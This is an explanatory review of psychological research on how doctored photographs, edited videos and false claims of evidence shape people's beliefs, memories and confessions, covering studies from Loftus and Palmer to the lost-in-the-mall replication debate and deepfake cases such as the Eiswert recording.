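# How realistic fabricated evidence about individuals affects their self-knowledge and testimony

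## What fabricated evidence can change: belief, memory and testimony

Fabricated evidence is a photograph, recording, document or report that someone has made or altered to show something false about a person. It can mislead outsiders, such as employers, police officers or jurors. It can also mislead the person it depicts, even though that person would seem to need no evidence about their own past. In experiments since the 1990s, psychologists have found that people who see or hear of convincing false evidence about themselves often accept it, and that some go on to recall things that never happened. The research bears on self-knowledge, meaning what people know of their own past, and on testimony, meaning what they tell others about it and whether others believe them.

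*Innocent But Proven Guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2008) describes a typical case. A camera filmed students at the University of Warwick as they gambled with fake money in a computer quiz. A green tick after a right answer meant they should take money from a "bank", and a red cross after a wrong one meant they should pay money back. Before the student returned a few hours later, the experimenters edited footage of a correct answer, replacing the tick on the screen with a cross, so that an honest player seemed to be taking money when they should have paid it back. They accused the student of breaking the rules, played the video and asked the student to sign a confession. After signing, one student told a stranger in the waiting room, who was secretly working for the experimenters, about taking the money and called the video "proof". When she asked whether the student remembered it, the student said,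 "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear."

The student had complied, which means agreeing to a false claim, whether or not one believes it. The student had also come to believe the accusation, which psychologists call internalisation. But the student had no false memory, which would have meant seeming to recall the act. Another player went further and explained the lapse, saying "I wasn't concentrating" and that they had got confused between two piles of money. This is confabulation, which means supplying invented details of a false event while taking them to be true. It can happen with or without a sense of reliving the scene.

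Police cases show the same split. *The Psychology of Confessions* (Kassin and Gudjonsson, 2004) distinguishes three kinds of false confession: voluntary, compliant and internalised. A suspect who complies may know they are innocent, but the confession still does harm. Kassin et al. (2025) list a higher chance of conviction and the corruption of other evidence in the case among the consequences of a false confession.

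Fabricated evidence may also leave a person's memory intact but cause others to disbelieve their testimony. A recording appeared to capture Eric Eiswert, a high-school principal in Maryland, making racist and antisemitic remarks. WMAR's *Man sentenced for framing school principal with AI, federal trial still pending* reports that he was adamant he had never spoken the words, suspected artificial intelligence, and received threats of violence. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the community believed the recording was real, and that police later announced someone had generated it with AI.

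### Remembering as reconstruction

Psychologists treat remembering as a reconstruction, in which people piece an event together from what they perceived and what they learned afterwards. *On the persuadability of memory* (Nash, Wheeler and Hope, 2015) cites a survey in which almost two-thirds of US respondents instead thought of memory as a kind of video. The Warwick student's readiness to defer to a video looks odd on that view.

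In the standard demonstration, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, varying one verb in the question. Students guessed an average of 40.8 miles per hour when they read that the cars "smashed" into each other, 34.0 when they read "hit", and 31.8 when they read "contacted". The real speed mattered less, with an average guess of 37.7 for a staged crash at 20 miles per hour and 36.1 for one of the crashes at 40.

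Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to test whether the verb changed students' memory of the crash or only nudged uncertain students towards a higher speed estimate. They showed 150 students a film of a crash, asked 50 of them about speed with "smashed" and 50 with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked all the students, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film contained none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed. Higher speed estimates explained part of the gap, but among students with similar estimates, the "smashed" group still said yes more often, by about 12 percentage points on average.

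Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a person sees and later hears about an event merge, until the person can no longer tell which source a detail came from. Psychologists now call the distortion of memory by later information the misinformation effect. The students' answers about broken glass are weaker evidence for it than their fame suggests. A student who thought of the crash as violent could have inferred that glass broke without remembering any, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish the two. Also, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said they had not seen broken glass.

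The review *False memories in forensic psychology* also stresses the difference between misremembering a detail and misremembering a whole event. A student who wrongly reports broken glass did see a crash, but fabricated evidence often concerns something that never happened. In one study, half the adults came to picture or remember a childhood hot-air balloon ride they had never taken after seeing a doctored photograph of it. A theory of such cases has to explain how people come to believe in an event as well as how they recall one.

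### Believing an event and remembering it

In 2004 Alan Scoboria, Giuliana Mazzoni and colleagues proposed a nested model of belief and memory. If people remember an event, they also believe it happened, and if they believe it happened, they also find it plausible. The reverse does not hold. People believe they had a first birthday without remembering it, and they find many events plausible that they don't think happened to them. The team asked people to rate ten possible childhood events for plausibility, belief and memory. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) reports that the belief ratings in that study equalled or exceeded the memory ratings on 95.7% of occasions.

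That figure is impressive, but it counts ties in the model's favour, including those where a person gives the lowest rating on both scales because they neither believe the event happened nor remember it. Rating belief higher than memory also does not establish that the belief came first. The remaining 4.3% seem to be more than noise, since some people keep a vivid memory of an event they no longer think took place.

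Later work has therefore treated belief and memory as two judgements that usually agree. Scoboria, Jackson and colleagues, in *The role of belief in occurrence within autobiographical memory*, argue that believing that an event happened is a decision separate from recollecting it. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* summarises their results as showing that sensory detail and a feeling of reliving the event predicted how strongly people recollected it but not how strongly they believed it had happened, while plausibility predicted belief but not recollection.

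Fabricated evidence changes people's beliefs more easily than their memories. Nash, Wheeler and Hope point out that persuasive tactics regularly produce false beliefs, but less often produce false memories to go with them. The Warwick student who believed the video but remembered nothing was a typical case.

### How outside evidence gets in

Source monitoring is how a person judges whether a mental image comes from experience, imagination or something another person showed them. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing, by relying on how easily the image comes to mind, how familiar it feels, and whether it includes colours, sounds and surroundings. Real memories tend to have these qualities, so an imagined scene with enough of them can pass for a memory, especially when the person is not checking carefully.

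Nash, Wade and Brewer, in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, describe three ways a doctored image might distort this judgement. It might make the false event feel familiar, and people easily misread familiarity. In one experiment they cite, adults grew more confident that a childhood event had happened to them if they had just unscrambled a word in its description, such as "dwniwo" for "window", apparently because they mistook the ease of solving the anagram for recognition. A doctored image might also supply visual detail for building a vivid scene. Or it might seem such good evidence that people lower their standard for what counts as a memory and accept a faint mental image they would otherwise dismiss.

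This last possibility belongs to a wider account by Mazzoni and Kirsch (2002), in *Autobiographical memories and beliefs*. They begin with a mistake they made when returning a rented car, as they tried to work out whose credit card the agent had used. Mazzoni clearly remembered handing over hers, and Kirsch agreed, but the agent had used Kirsch's. They propose that people decide how to answer questions about their past, using whatever information they have at that moment and their beliefs about how memory works. The model is "metacognitive" because it concerns people's thinking about their own minds.

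Suppose somebody tells you that you did something this morning, and you don't remember it. You might think that you would remember it if it had happened, so you take the lack of memory as evidence against the claim and reject it. But you might decide that the act was too trivial to remember, or that your memory is not reliable enough to tell. You then turn to other evidence, such as how plausible the event is, what other people say, and what a recording shows. If this evidence makes the event seem likely enough, you believe it happened. That belief can make you less careful about source monitoring, which is judging where a mental image came from. You may then mistake a clear picture of the event, perhaps formed while you were trying to work out how it happened, for a memory.

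False evidence can therefore act at more than one step. Nash and Wade expected that telling students about a video would weaken their trust in their own memory, and that showing them the video would also give them something else to rely on. Memory distrust, a loss of confidence in one's own memory that leads a person to rely on outside sources, is reasonable enough when those sources are honest.

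An important defence against fabricated evidence is the reasoning "I would remember that". Nash and Wade recognised that it might have protected their students, because memories of recent events are usually detailed, and having no memory of something from the same morning should seem suspicious. But a person can have a lapse of attention during a quiz without noticing. An innocent suspect accused of a violent attack has much better reason to trust their lack of memory, so results from quizzes do not automatically apply to that suspect. Nash, Wheeler and Hope suspected that social pressure could weaken this defence, but in 2015 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

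### Kinds of fabrication

Wholly synthetic media have no original. The Eiswert recording was one example. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) covered a video that attributed false testimony to a private citizen, Zyon Lewis, who said he was not the man in it. Such media are usually called deepfakes, meaning synthetic images, audio or video that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Usage of the term varies widely. The survey *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects several hundred descriptions from the research literature, some about swapped faces in video and others about imitated voices.

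Most of what edited genuine media show can be true. In the Warwick clip, only one symbol on a screen was changed. The students could recognise themselves, the room and the game, which gave them reason to believe the one false detail. Other edits are nastier. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* that TikTok users had altered real arrest videos to show police officers kissing and groping the women in custody.

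Someone can falsely claim that evidence exists without forging any. Half of the students in Nash and Wade's experiment never saw a video; the experimenter only told them that one existed. Such a claim takes little effort and gives the accused person nothing to inspect for flaws. American police may legally make such claims to suspects.

Someone might alter a record of a person's words by changing an answer in a transcript, signed statement or saved conversation. The person did speak on that occasion, so only the wording is in dispute. Few people remember exact wording, so the thought "I would remember that" probably helps them less in rejecting an altered record than in rejecting an accusation about a whole event.

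### How researchers measure the effects

Compliance is the simplest to score. Nash and Wade counted any student who signed the confession at the first or second request as complying. Signing cost students the £6 fee, while refusing meant a meeting with the professor in charge, so students might have signed because they believed they were guilty or only because they wanted to leave.

Researchers often measure belief and memory on separate rating scales. Nash, Wade and Brewer asked people about simple actions such as saluting. The belief scale ran from 1, "I definitely did not do this", to 8, "I definitely did do this"; the memory scale ran from "No memory of doing this" to "Clear and detailed memory of doing this". They counted only ratings of 7 or 8 as false beliefs or false memories, to exclude slight changes in confidence. They also asked about actions that the person had neither performed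 nor seen on video, which provided a baseline. This is needed because people rarely give every such action the lowest possible score. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, these actions received an average belief rating of 2.20 out of 8 before anyone revealed the deception. Clark and colleagues always asked the memory questions first because participants in a pilot understood the difference between belief and memory better in that order. They accepted the risk that the memory answers would influence the belief answers.

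Participants who rate their memory on a scale know that it is under study. Nash and Wade avoided this by covertly recording the waiting-room conversation, which also removed much of the motive to please the experimenter. Two observers coded the transcripts. They counted "I think I messed up his experiment" as partial internalisation and "I took money when I was supposed to give it back" as full. They coded speculation about how the error might have happened separately from a confident account of how it did. In the first experiment, the observers agreed on 83% of cases for both internalisation and confabulation. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.67 for internalisation and only 0.47 for confabulation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When the observers disagreed, the researchers used the more cautious code. Even so, a student who says "I took money" may just be repeating the charge,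 and Nash and Wade called for measures based on behaviour.

Studies of childhood memories rely more on interviews. *Unringing the bell* describes one in which participants sat through three interviews about plausible events that had never happened, and coders then searched the transcripts for false memories. It can be hard to know whether a memory is false. In "lost in the mall" studies, researchers suggest to adults that they once got lost in a shopping centre as children, and some of those adults may really have been lost somewhere. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* reports a reanalysis by Andrews and Brewin, who found that 30.9% of participants in one such study described a relevant but different experience. The share was 50% among those the original coders had judged to have a full false memory. Some of these people may have attached a real memory to the wrong occasion, which is a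 smaller error than inventing an event.

In all these measures, participants who hold firm either refuse to sign or give a low rating. To study whether anyone believes them, researchers need a second group of participants, who see the evidence, hear the denial and decide which to believe.

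## Doctored photographs and false memories of childhood

Adults expect to have forgotten most of what they did at age five, so not remembering an event from that age gives them little reason to deny that it happened. Psychologists who wanted to plant memories of whole events therefore began with childhood. At first they gave people written stories and said that a relative had supplied them. Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002) used a doctored photograph instead in *A picture is worth a thousand lies*.

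The researchers recruited 20 students in New Zealand through relatives who knew about the deception. Each relative supplied photographs of the student between the ages of four and eight and confirmed that the student had never ridden in a hot-air balloon. The researchers chose a balloon ride because most New Zealanders could have taken one, yet a family would be likely to remember it. They used Photoshop to cut the child and at least one family member out of a real photograph and paste them into a picture of a balloon. They printed the result in black and white and put it third in a booklet with three genuine photographs of events such as birthdays and holidays.

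Kimberley Wade interviewed each student three times over one to two weeks. She said the study was about how people reminisce, and asked for everything they could remember about each photograph. Nobody remembered the balloon ride on first seeing the picture. Wade told the students that many people can't recall childhood events at first, and gave them a few minutes to concentrate. If that failed, she used guided imagery, asking the student to close their eyes, picture being back in the balloon, and think about the weather, who was with them and what they could see over the side of the basket. The students took the booklet home and spent a few minutes each night trying to recall whatever they had forgotten. Wade repeated the imagery exercise in the second interview and asked for a full account again in the third.

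One student said in the first interview that they had "no memory whatsoever" of the ride. By the third, the same student was "pretty certain" it had happened in sixth grade, at the local school, where people could pay about $10 to go up some 20 metres. The student said it would have been a Saturday, and that their mother was on the ground taking the photograph.

Five raters, including Wade and Maryanne Garry, sorted the reports. They classed a false memory as clear if the student said they remembered the ride and consistently added details that were not in the picture, and as partial if the student added details, such as feelings or who was present, without claiming to remember the ride. After the first interview there were one clear and six partial false memories. After the third there were four clear and six partial, which gives the well-known figure of 10 out of 20 students.

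The students' confidence ratings suggest that the partial cases were weak. Students with clear false memories were on average 66.7% confident that the ride had happened, while those with partial ones were only 25.0% confident, hardly more than the students who had tried to recall the ride and produced only images (20.0%). A typical student with a "partial false memory" thus thought the ride probably hadn't happened. The sample was also so small, at 20 people, that an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%.

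Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues, in *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, repeated the experiment in Norway with a ride on a Viking ship as the false event. According to *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, four of their 20 participants had a clear or partial false memory after the first interview and eight after the third. Six of those eight had clear memories, more than in New Zealand. Across the two experiments, 10 of the 40 participants ended with a clear false memory.

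### Whether the photograph does the work

Everybody in the balloon study saw a doctored photograph, and those who couldn't remember the ride also did the imagery exercises, so the results can't show how much the photograph contributed. The students' reports provide some evidence. Wade and colleagues split each report into clauses and checked which details a student could have got from the picture. On average, fewer than 30% of the clauses contained such details, for both the genuine photographs and the fake one. The students drew the rest from imagination, the imagery exercises and their real lives. Students often made remarks such as "Well, it's a photograph, so it must have happened," and Wade and colleagues suspected that the picture served mainly as proof.

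If a doctored photograph works mainly as proof that an event happened, a story from a trusted relative might work as well. In 2005 Garry and Wade gave some people a doctored photograph of the balloon ride and others a short written description of it. The description said little more than that the person had gone up with a named relative at a certain age, and that ropes had kept the balloon from going far. The description produced more false images and memories than the photograph did.

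Wade, Garry and colleagues summarise possible reasons for this in *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*. A photograph fixes how the balloon and its passengers look, whereas someone reading a description can imagine the ride in any field they know, with likely companions. Garry and Wade also thought that people take in a description more easily than a photograph of an unfamiliar scene, and that this ease, or fluency, makes the event feel familiar, as the anagram of "window" did. A photograph also gives a sceptical viewer more to check. For example, they might recognise the picture of their father from another snapshot.

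*Anchoring effects* also describes an experiment in which researchers gave 53 people in New Zealand and Britain a booklet of photographs and a booklet of descriptions, a few days apart and in either order. People tend to give more weight to the evidence they see first, so starting with the description, which is more suggestive, could lead to more false memories. But people who start with a description might imagine a balloon that doesn't match the one in the photograph, notice the difference and grow suspicious.

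The results gave more support to the first prediction. A week after the first interview, people who had read the description first were more likely to report images or memories of the ride, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = .04). Judges who read the transcripts also rated these people's belief in the ride higher, at an average of 4.1 against 3.4 on a five-point scale. This gap remained among people who reported no images or memories. Judges rated 83% of all participants as moderately or strongly convinced that they had taken the ride.

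The experiment also weakens the case that descriptions produce more false memories than photographs do. At the first interview, when each person had seen only one kind of evidence, it did not reproduce Garry and Wade's result. The researchers suggested two reasons. Garry and Wade had named the person's home town in the description, and they had mixed photographs and descriptions in the same booklet, which might have made the description seem easier to take in by contrast. If either reason is right, the advantage of descriptions depends on how researchers write and present them.

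A genuine photograph can strengthen a false story even if it doesn't show the event. Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues, in *True Photographs and False Memories*, told 45 Canadian students about a prank from their first or second year of school. The story, supposedly from a parent, used the teacher's real name and said that the student and a friend had slid Slime, a brightly coloured toy goo, into the teacher's desk. The researchers also gave 23 randomly chosen students their class photograph from that year. All the students did imagery exercises and spent a week trying to remember the prank, with a telephone call halfway through to encourage them.

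By the end of the week, judges classed 65.2% of the students who had received a photograph as remembering the prank, compared with 22.7% of the others. The judges did not know who had received one. Students with false memories of the prank rated their sense of reliving it, and their confidence that it had happened, about as highly as they did for true events from later school years. "No way! I remember it! That is so weird!" one said on learning that the prank had never happened.

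Students were randomly assigned to receive a photograph or not, so this study provides much better evidence than the balloon study that photographs have an effect. Both groups reported working on the memory about six times during the week, so by their own account the effect wasn't simply due to extra effort. Lindsay and colleagues suggested that the class photograph made the story seem more authoritative and helped students speculate, for instance about which classmate had been their accomplice.

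*A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) pooled 423 transcripts and found a similar pattern. The rate of false memories was 30.4% overall, but 46.1% when researchers included personal details, asked people to imagine the event and did not show a photograph of it. This comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them could explain the result. More than half of the transcripts came from balloon studies, while the other studies used events such as trouble with a teacher or spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. Doctored photographs may seem less effective partly because it is harder to implant a false memory of a balloon ride than of these other events.

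Together, these experiments suggest that a photograph is most effective when it makes an event believable but leaves the person to imagine it, as a class photograph does. A doctored picture of the event itself is convincing but limits what the person can imagine. None of the experiments tested this directly by comparing a class photograph with a doctored one for the same event.

### Getting lost in the mall

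The story method goes back to Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell, who in 1995 gave 24 people four short accounts of their childhood. Three were true, and the fourth was a false account of getting lost in a shopping mall. After a written questionnaire and two interviews, six people (25%) reported remembering the false event in part or in full. Loftus and Pickrell called this an "existence proof", meaning evidence that such a memory is possible, and said they could not estimate how many people were susceptible. Expert witnesses nevertheless often cite the study in court to cast doubt on accusers, as one did at the trial of the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

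Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the original lost-in-the-mall study with 123 people in Ireland, after publishing their methods and planned analyses. In one of their invented stories, a five-year-old ran ahead into a supermarket to choose sweets, could not find their mother, and cried until an elderly lady helped. Interviewers used prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you." Coders judged that 15% of participants had a false memory at the questionnaire, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. Of the 43 people judged to have one at the second interview, 10 were rated as having a full memory and 33 a partial one.

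At the end of the second interview, Murphy and colleagues also asked participants directly whether they remembered getting lost. Only 14% said they did. Another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. The invented story led many more participants to believe they had been lost than to remember it, even after weeks of encouragement to remember.

Some of that belief may not have come from the story. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review by the psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, points out that implantation studies do not systematically measure what people believe beforehand. Murphy and colleagues didn't measure this either, and getting lost in a shop is common. They turned away 63 people, about a third of those who started, because a relative said they might have got lost in a shop as a child. Some relatives of the remaining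 participants may have forgotten a real incident or never heard of it. Murphy and colleagues found three people who remembered the event from start to finish and still did after learning of the deception. Excluding them lowered the coded rate only to 33%.

The false memories were also weaker than the true ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, people coded as having a false memory rated their willingness to testify that they had got lost at 3.5 on average, compared with 6.7 for true events. Those who themselves said they remembered getting lost averaged 5.3. When the interviewer explained that one of the four events was invented, 85% of all participants identified it. They could have done so by elimination, without having doubted the event earlier, because many of the true events were ones their families often talked about.

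Outsiders were easier to convince than the interviewees themselves. Murphy and colleagues showed extracts from the interviews to 1,006 mock jurors, without warning them that some events were invented. When the speaker said they remembered getting lost, jurors judged that it had really happened 70% of the time. They still did so 58% of the time when the speaker said they neither remembered nor believed it, so the false memory added only about 12 percentage points.

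### What counts as an implanted memory

The rate of false memories an experiment reports depends heavily on what its coders count as a false memory. For the Slime study, *Photoshop Your Past*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, gives rates of just under half without a class photograph and more than 70% with one. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives 23% and 65%. Both pairs are correct, but the first includes students who described mental images of the prank without taking them for memories, and the second leaves them out. Lindsay and colleagues themselves warned against treating such images as false memories, since the students who reported them gave ratings much closer to those of students with no memory at all.

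Scoboria and colleagues applied one set of rules for identifying false memories to transcripts from eight studies. A partial false memory required at least moderate acceptance that the event had happened, some mental imagery, and some detail beyond what the researcher had suggested. A full memory required moderate amounts of imagery and added detail, and a "robust" one also required strong acceptance. They did not rely on the words "I remember", which a person may say to please the interviewer. They also did not count anyone who denied having a memory, including the roughly one person in ten who did so after giving a vivid report.

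The table shows how the rate changes within each set of data as the rule becomes stricter.

| Data | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wade and colleagues: balloon photograph | Clear or partial memory | 50% |
| | Clear memory only | 20% |
| Lindsay and colleagues: story with class photograph | Memory or images | 78.2% |
| | Memory only | 65.2% |
| Lindsay and colleagues: story alone | Memory or images | 45.5% |
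| | Memory only | 22.7% |
| Scoboria and colleagues: eight studies pooled | Some acceptance, or any memory | 53.4% |
| | Partial, full or robust memory | 30.4% |
| | Full or robust memory | 21.9% |
| | Robust memory only | 11.1% |
| Murphy and colleagues: lost in the mall | Participant reports memory or belief | 66% |
| | Coders find full or partial memory | 35% |
| | Participant reports memory | 14% |
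| | Coders find full memory | 8% |

A later study of false memories of committing crime reported a rate of 70%, which also fell when the transcripts were recoded. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) applied two established coding schemes and got 26% and 30%.

In their review, Brewin and Andrews concluded that, on average, about 15% of participants in implantation experiments appeared to develop full false memories. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the true figure is higher, that false memories grow richer and more common with each interview, and that even 15% would be a serious problem. In *False Memories and Free Speech*, Brewin and Andrews answered by citing a pooled recoding, then unpublished, that put about 20% of cases in its two strictest categories. The two sides were thus only a few percentage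 points apart on full false memories. They disagreed far more about whether partial ones should count as false memories.

The dispute revived when Murphy and colleagues made their transcripts public. In a reanalysis published in December 2024, Andrews and Brewin divided the invented story into six core details: being about five, getting lost for a long time, crying, being in the suggested shop, meeting an older woman who helped, and rejoining the family. Their Scientific American article, *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, reports that nobody recalled all six. On average, people with a supposedly full memory recalled fewer than three, and those with a partial memory recalled about one. A fifth of the full group and 60% of the partial group did not explicitly remember getting lost. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements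 of false memory* (2025) reports that 30% of those with a coded false memory recalled none of the six details with any confidence.

Andrews and Brewin add that participants who described real experiences of getting lost clearly distinguished them from the suggested event. One said, "I don't really remember that one", and added that getting lost in the shop had been "a regular occurrence". Andrews and Brewin excluded people with similar real experiences and counted only those who both gave enough core details and said they remembered the event. This left five of 123 people, or 4%.

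Two replies followed in 2025. *Still Lost in the Mall*, by Wade, Loftus and others, argues that memory is reconstructive, so a false memory should be expected to contain pieces of real ones, general knowledge and guesswork. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, objected to counting details. As *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* reports, they noted that none of the people with full memories had mentioned being five years old, a detail most people would leave out when telling such a story. The count also gave the name of the shop as much weight as getting lost.

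Counting matching details can mislead, as in the case of the student who "remembered" the balloon ride. The student placed the ride in sixth grade, although the picture showed a child of eight or younger, and added a price, a school and a day of the week. A coder looking for the photograph's details in this account would have found few, even though it was one of the clearest false memories in the study. The objection about real experiences is strong for the mall story but much weaker for the balloon and Viking-ship studies, since few children take such rides and a family would probably know about them.

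Neither side can claim that its coding is precise. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) point out in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* that agreement between coders, corrected for chance, was only 0.60 in the replication and as low as 0.49 in the reanalysis. They doubt that another team would get the same numbers even with the same instructions. The 4% figure comes from applying several exclusions, each of which can remove some genuine false memories along with the doubtful ones, so it is better read as a lower limit than as an estimate. The 35% figure is too high for memories of a whole event because it includes people who recalled only a fragment and others who denied remembering anything.

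Szojka and colleagues also question whether any of these rates apply outside the laboratory. Participants heard a plausible story, believed that it came from a trusted relative, had no reason to suspect a trick, and were repeatedly encouraged to remember. Szojka and colleagues argue that allegations of child sexual abuse arise in very different conditions, in which children are often reluctant to speak and investigators test what they say. Wade and colleagues argue instead that real cases can involve stronger suggestion than an experimenter would use. The objection is weaker for fabricated photographs, because a forger can also choose a plausible event and present the photograph as coming from a relative. Plausibility does seem to matter. In a 1997 experiment, when a sibling suggested to participants that they had once had an enema as a child, none of them came to remember it.

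## Doctored video of a person's own recent actions

Recent actions are a harder test for fabricated evidence than childhood events, because most adults would expect to remember saluting in front of a camera two days ago. Researchers can also be more certain of what really happened, because they can film the whole laboratory session, whereas the childhood studies relied on relatives.

Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009), in *Digitally manipulating memory*, had people watch and copy simple actions. The participants then viewed doctored videos suggesting that they had performed extra actions, and they imagined performing some of these extra actions and some others. Two weeks later they took a memory test. Either the videos or the imagining alone was often enough to distort their beliefs and memories. When the researchers combined the two, the effects added up, and the combined effect may have been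 larger than the sum of the separate effects.

Psychologists already knew that imagining an action could do this. In Goff and Roediger's experiments, reported in *Imagination inflation for action events*, people heard statements such as "Break the toothpick" and performed or imagined some of the actions. In a later session, they imagined actions up to five times each. Repeated imagining led people to remember doing things they had only imagined.

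In a second experiment, Nash and colleagues used a simple forgery with 60 students and staff at the University of Warwick. Each participant sat across a table from a research assistant, who performed an action for 15 seconds, such as looking under the table. The participant then copied it for 15 seconds. They repeated this for 26 actions in total. After the participant left, the assistant filmed herself performing two more actions, chosen from clapping, saluting, clicking her fingers and flexing her arm. The researchers then used a split screen to join this footage to a spare shot of the participant watching her do something else.

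The doctored clip seemed to show, for example, the participant watching the assistant salute. It did not show the participant saluting, but participants had copied every action they watched, so anyone who accepted the clip as real had good reason to conclude that they had saluted too.

Two days after the first session, participants came back and watched 12 ten-second clips, two of them fake. The experimenter did not say where the clips came from. To make sure participants paid attention, she had them estimate how often they performed each action in an average week and then, on a second viewing, write down its name. After five minutes of anagrams, they took a surprise test, rating how strongly they believed they had performed each of 28 actions and how well they remembered doing so. These included the two actions in the fake clips and two comparison actions that they had neither performed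 nor seen.

### Familiarity, imagery or credibility

To find out whether doctored images work through familiarity, visual detail or credibility, Nash and colleagues made three versions of the video and showed each to a third of the participants. The first was the composite, which showed the participant. The second used the same clips but covered the participant's half of the screen, leaving only the assistant. The third showed a stranger performing the actions in a different room.

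All three versions show somebody performing the action, so if familiarity alone explained the effect, they should work about equally well. If visual detail matters, both videos of the assistant should work better than the one of the stranger, because they show the right person in the right room. If people treat the video as proof, the version they appear in should work better than the other two.

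All three videos raised ratings of both belief and memory above those for the comparison actions, even the stranger's video, which contained no evidence about the participant. The video that showed the participant had a far stronger effect, exceeding each of the others by more than 1.24 standard deviations on both scales (psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large). With the participant covered up, the video of the assistant had about the same effect as the stranger's. The two differed by 0.02 standard deviations for belief and 0.20 for memory, and neither difference was statistically significant.

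Nash and colleagues concluded that familiarity and credibility both contribute to the effect of a doctored video, and that credibility accounts for most of it. They found no evidence that matching visual detail adds anything. This last result is the least secure because, with 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably have detected only a large difference. Participants also took the test within minutes of seeing the video, and the researchers thought that vivid imagery might matter more after a long delay or for an event in the distant past. In the earlier experiment, which had a two-week delay, imagining an action did add to the effect of a video.

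It is also uncertain whether familiarity explains the effect of the stranger's video. *Observation Inflation*, a 2010 paper in Psychological Science, reports three experiments in which people watched someone else perform actions and later falsely remembered having done the actions themselves. The actions were ordinary ones, such as shaking a bottle or shuffling a deck of cards, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *False Memories of Self-Performance Result From Watching Others' Actions*. The proposed explanation is that people simulate an action when they watch it, much as they do when they imagine it, and can later mistake the resulting representation of the movement for a memory of doing it. Familiarity and simulation would each raise ratings for all three videos, so the Warwick experiment can't distinguish between them.

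Nash and colleagues considered two alternative explanations of their main result. One was that people believed the video showing themselves more because it was the most familiar. Some evidence supported this. For actions that people really had performed, average belief was 7.35 out of 8 among those who saw the stranger, 7.77 among those who saw the assistant, and 7.93 among those who also saw themselves. But replacing the stranger with the assistant did not increase belief in the fake actions, so the researchers thought it unlikely that a further gain in familiarity could explain the large jump in that belief when participants also saw themselves. This argument is reasonable, although the ratings for real actions were too close to the top of the scale to give a good measure of that further gain.

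The other possibility is that footage of themselves helped people to picture themselves performing an action. If so, it should have helped with any action, including those not in the video. Their belief ratings for the comparison actions were slightly higher, at 2.28 against 1.95 in each of the other groups, but the difference was not significant. Nash and colleagues had also subtracted these ratings before comparing the videos, which they argued would cancel out any such help. But the subtraction removes only a general boost to imagination, not one specific to the clip, and a shot of yourself sitting opposite someone who is saluting probably helps you to imagine a salute more than a clap.

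Participants don't seem to have been humouring the experimenter. Of the 20 who saw themselves, only two guessed that the experiment had to do with fake video, and many were surprised to learn that it did. "That's really weird, I didn't even notice!" one said. When the researchers asked all 60 to pick out the two actions they had never performed, 60% got both right, but many said they were making educated guesses. One suggested clicking fingers, "although I'm sure I did that one".

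### Remembering without believing

After the researchers explained the trick, many participants in these experiments said they could "still remember" performing the fake actions. Psychologists call this a non-believed memory, a memory-like experience of an event that the person no longer believes happened. The best-known example comes from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who vividly remembered a man trying to kidnap him when he was an infant. Years later he learned that his nanny had made the story up, but he could still picture the scene. Many adults have a milder version, a memory of Santa Claus coming down the chimney.

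Clark and colleagues cite a survey of 1,593 undergraduates in which nearly a quarter reported a memory of something they did not believe had happened. The most common reason for giving up the belief was that someone had told them it was wrong. Debriefing, in which researchers reveal a deception at the end of an experiment, also tells people that a belief is wrong, so Clark and colleagues used it to try to produce such non-believed memories.

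They tested 20 people with the copied-actions procedure and the composite video. About four hours after the memory test, they told the participants which clips were doctored and asked for new ratings. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 8, were as follows.

| Rating | Kind of action | Before debriefing | After debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Genuine | 7.15 | 6.48 |
| | Fake | 5.93 | 2.63 |
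| | Unseen | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| Memory | Genuine | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| | Fake | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| | Unseen | 2.33 | 2.55 |

Debriefing eliminated the video's effect on belief, so people thought they were no more likely to have performed a fake action than an unseen one. Their memory ratings for fake actions also fell, but stayed significantly above those for unseen actions. The gap on the memory scale shrank from about 3.5 points to about 1.2, so roughly a third of the original effect remained.

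Most people's remaining memories were faint. The average rating of 3.73 was below the middle of the scale, and when participants described their memories in more detail, fake actions as a group did not differ significantly from unseen ones in visual detail, feeling or the sense of reliving. A minority kept much stronger memories. After debriefing, people rated their memory at least three points above their belief for 25% of the fake actions, compared with 5% before. Clark and colleagues also examined the ten cases, across all kinds of action, in which a person gave a memory rating of 7 or 8 without a matching belief. These resembled ordinary believed memories in how strongly people felt they were recollecting something. But ten cases are very few, and some may not have come from the doctored video, since people occasionally reported non-believed memories of genuine and unseen actions too.

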